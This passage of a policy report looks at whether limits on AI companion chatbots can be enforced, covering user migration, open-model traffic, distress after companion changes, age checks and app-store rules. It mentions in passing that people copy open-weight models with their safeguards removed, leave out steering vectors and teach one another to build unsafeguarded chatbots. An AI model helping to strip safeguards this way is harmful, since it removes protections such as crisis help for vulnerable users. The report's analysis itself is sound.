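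Many users think of a companion as separate from the software that runs it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed about 800 Reddit posts, describes people carrying chat logs, summaries and personality prompts from one service to another. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid."

These accounts show that people can move, but not how many do. People who gave up had less reason to post about it, and most of the accounts PC Gamer found were also promoting something for sale. A new model is also not always a satisfactory substitute. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that people's stated reasons for wanting it back included doubts that its replacements were adequate.

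Traffic figures suggest a wider shift towards openly downloadable models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Between May and late 2025, closed models' share of roleplay traffic fell from about 70% to 42%, with open models making up the rest. Some of the researchers work for OpenRouter and others for an investment firm. Their roleplay category includes games as well as companions. Better or cheaper open models could explain the change even if restrictions played no part.

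Restrictions can also hurt people who were already attached. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the language of related Reddit forums before and after 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew a companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because the study included changes that didn't completely cut off access only if users had reacted badly. Several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship, or when the company gave users less help with the transition.

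A limit that applied to every service at once would leave users fewer unrestricted services to switch to. App stores could enforce it by refusing apps that had not passed a test for it, as China's rules already require for safety assessments. This would give Apple and Google more power over what people may use, and it wouldn't cover companion services that run in a web browser.

If the limit applied only to minors, services would also have to check ages. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a small roleplay app, told the Bureau that stronger checks would drive users away. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes someone who left a platform because they feared that a face scan to check their age would expose their identity.

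### Models that anyone can download

A limit is hardest to enforce on models whose files anyone can copy and run. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that people repeatedly copy versions without the original safeguards, in compressed forms that run on consumer hardware.

Secret prompts and independent testing would still work on the files a company such as Meta releases, but the score would be a poor guide to how altered copies behave. If a company used a steering vector to limit an open model's emotional warmth, anyone running the model could leave the vector out.

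Tests of the whole product and checks on live use would still work wherever a business hosts the model. OpenCharacter let users use their own models, including some without safeguards, but a regulator could still have held the company responsible for what it offered. App-store rules would apply to such a business only if it distributed an app. None of the countermeasures would work on a model that someone runs privately at home, because there is no company to inspect and nobody else sees the conversations.

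The number of people who run their own models for companionship is unknown, because OpenRouter's figures leave those models out. PC Gamer says running one is still very demanding on hardware and leaves less room for a long conversation, so probably only a minority do it for now. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users are teaching one another to build chatbots without safeguards.

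A limit on hosted services could still cover most people, since most companionship happens on general-purpose assistants. But the people most willing to build a replacement at home may well be the most attached, and they would then lose every safeguard, including help in a crisis.
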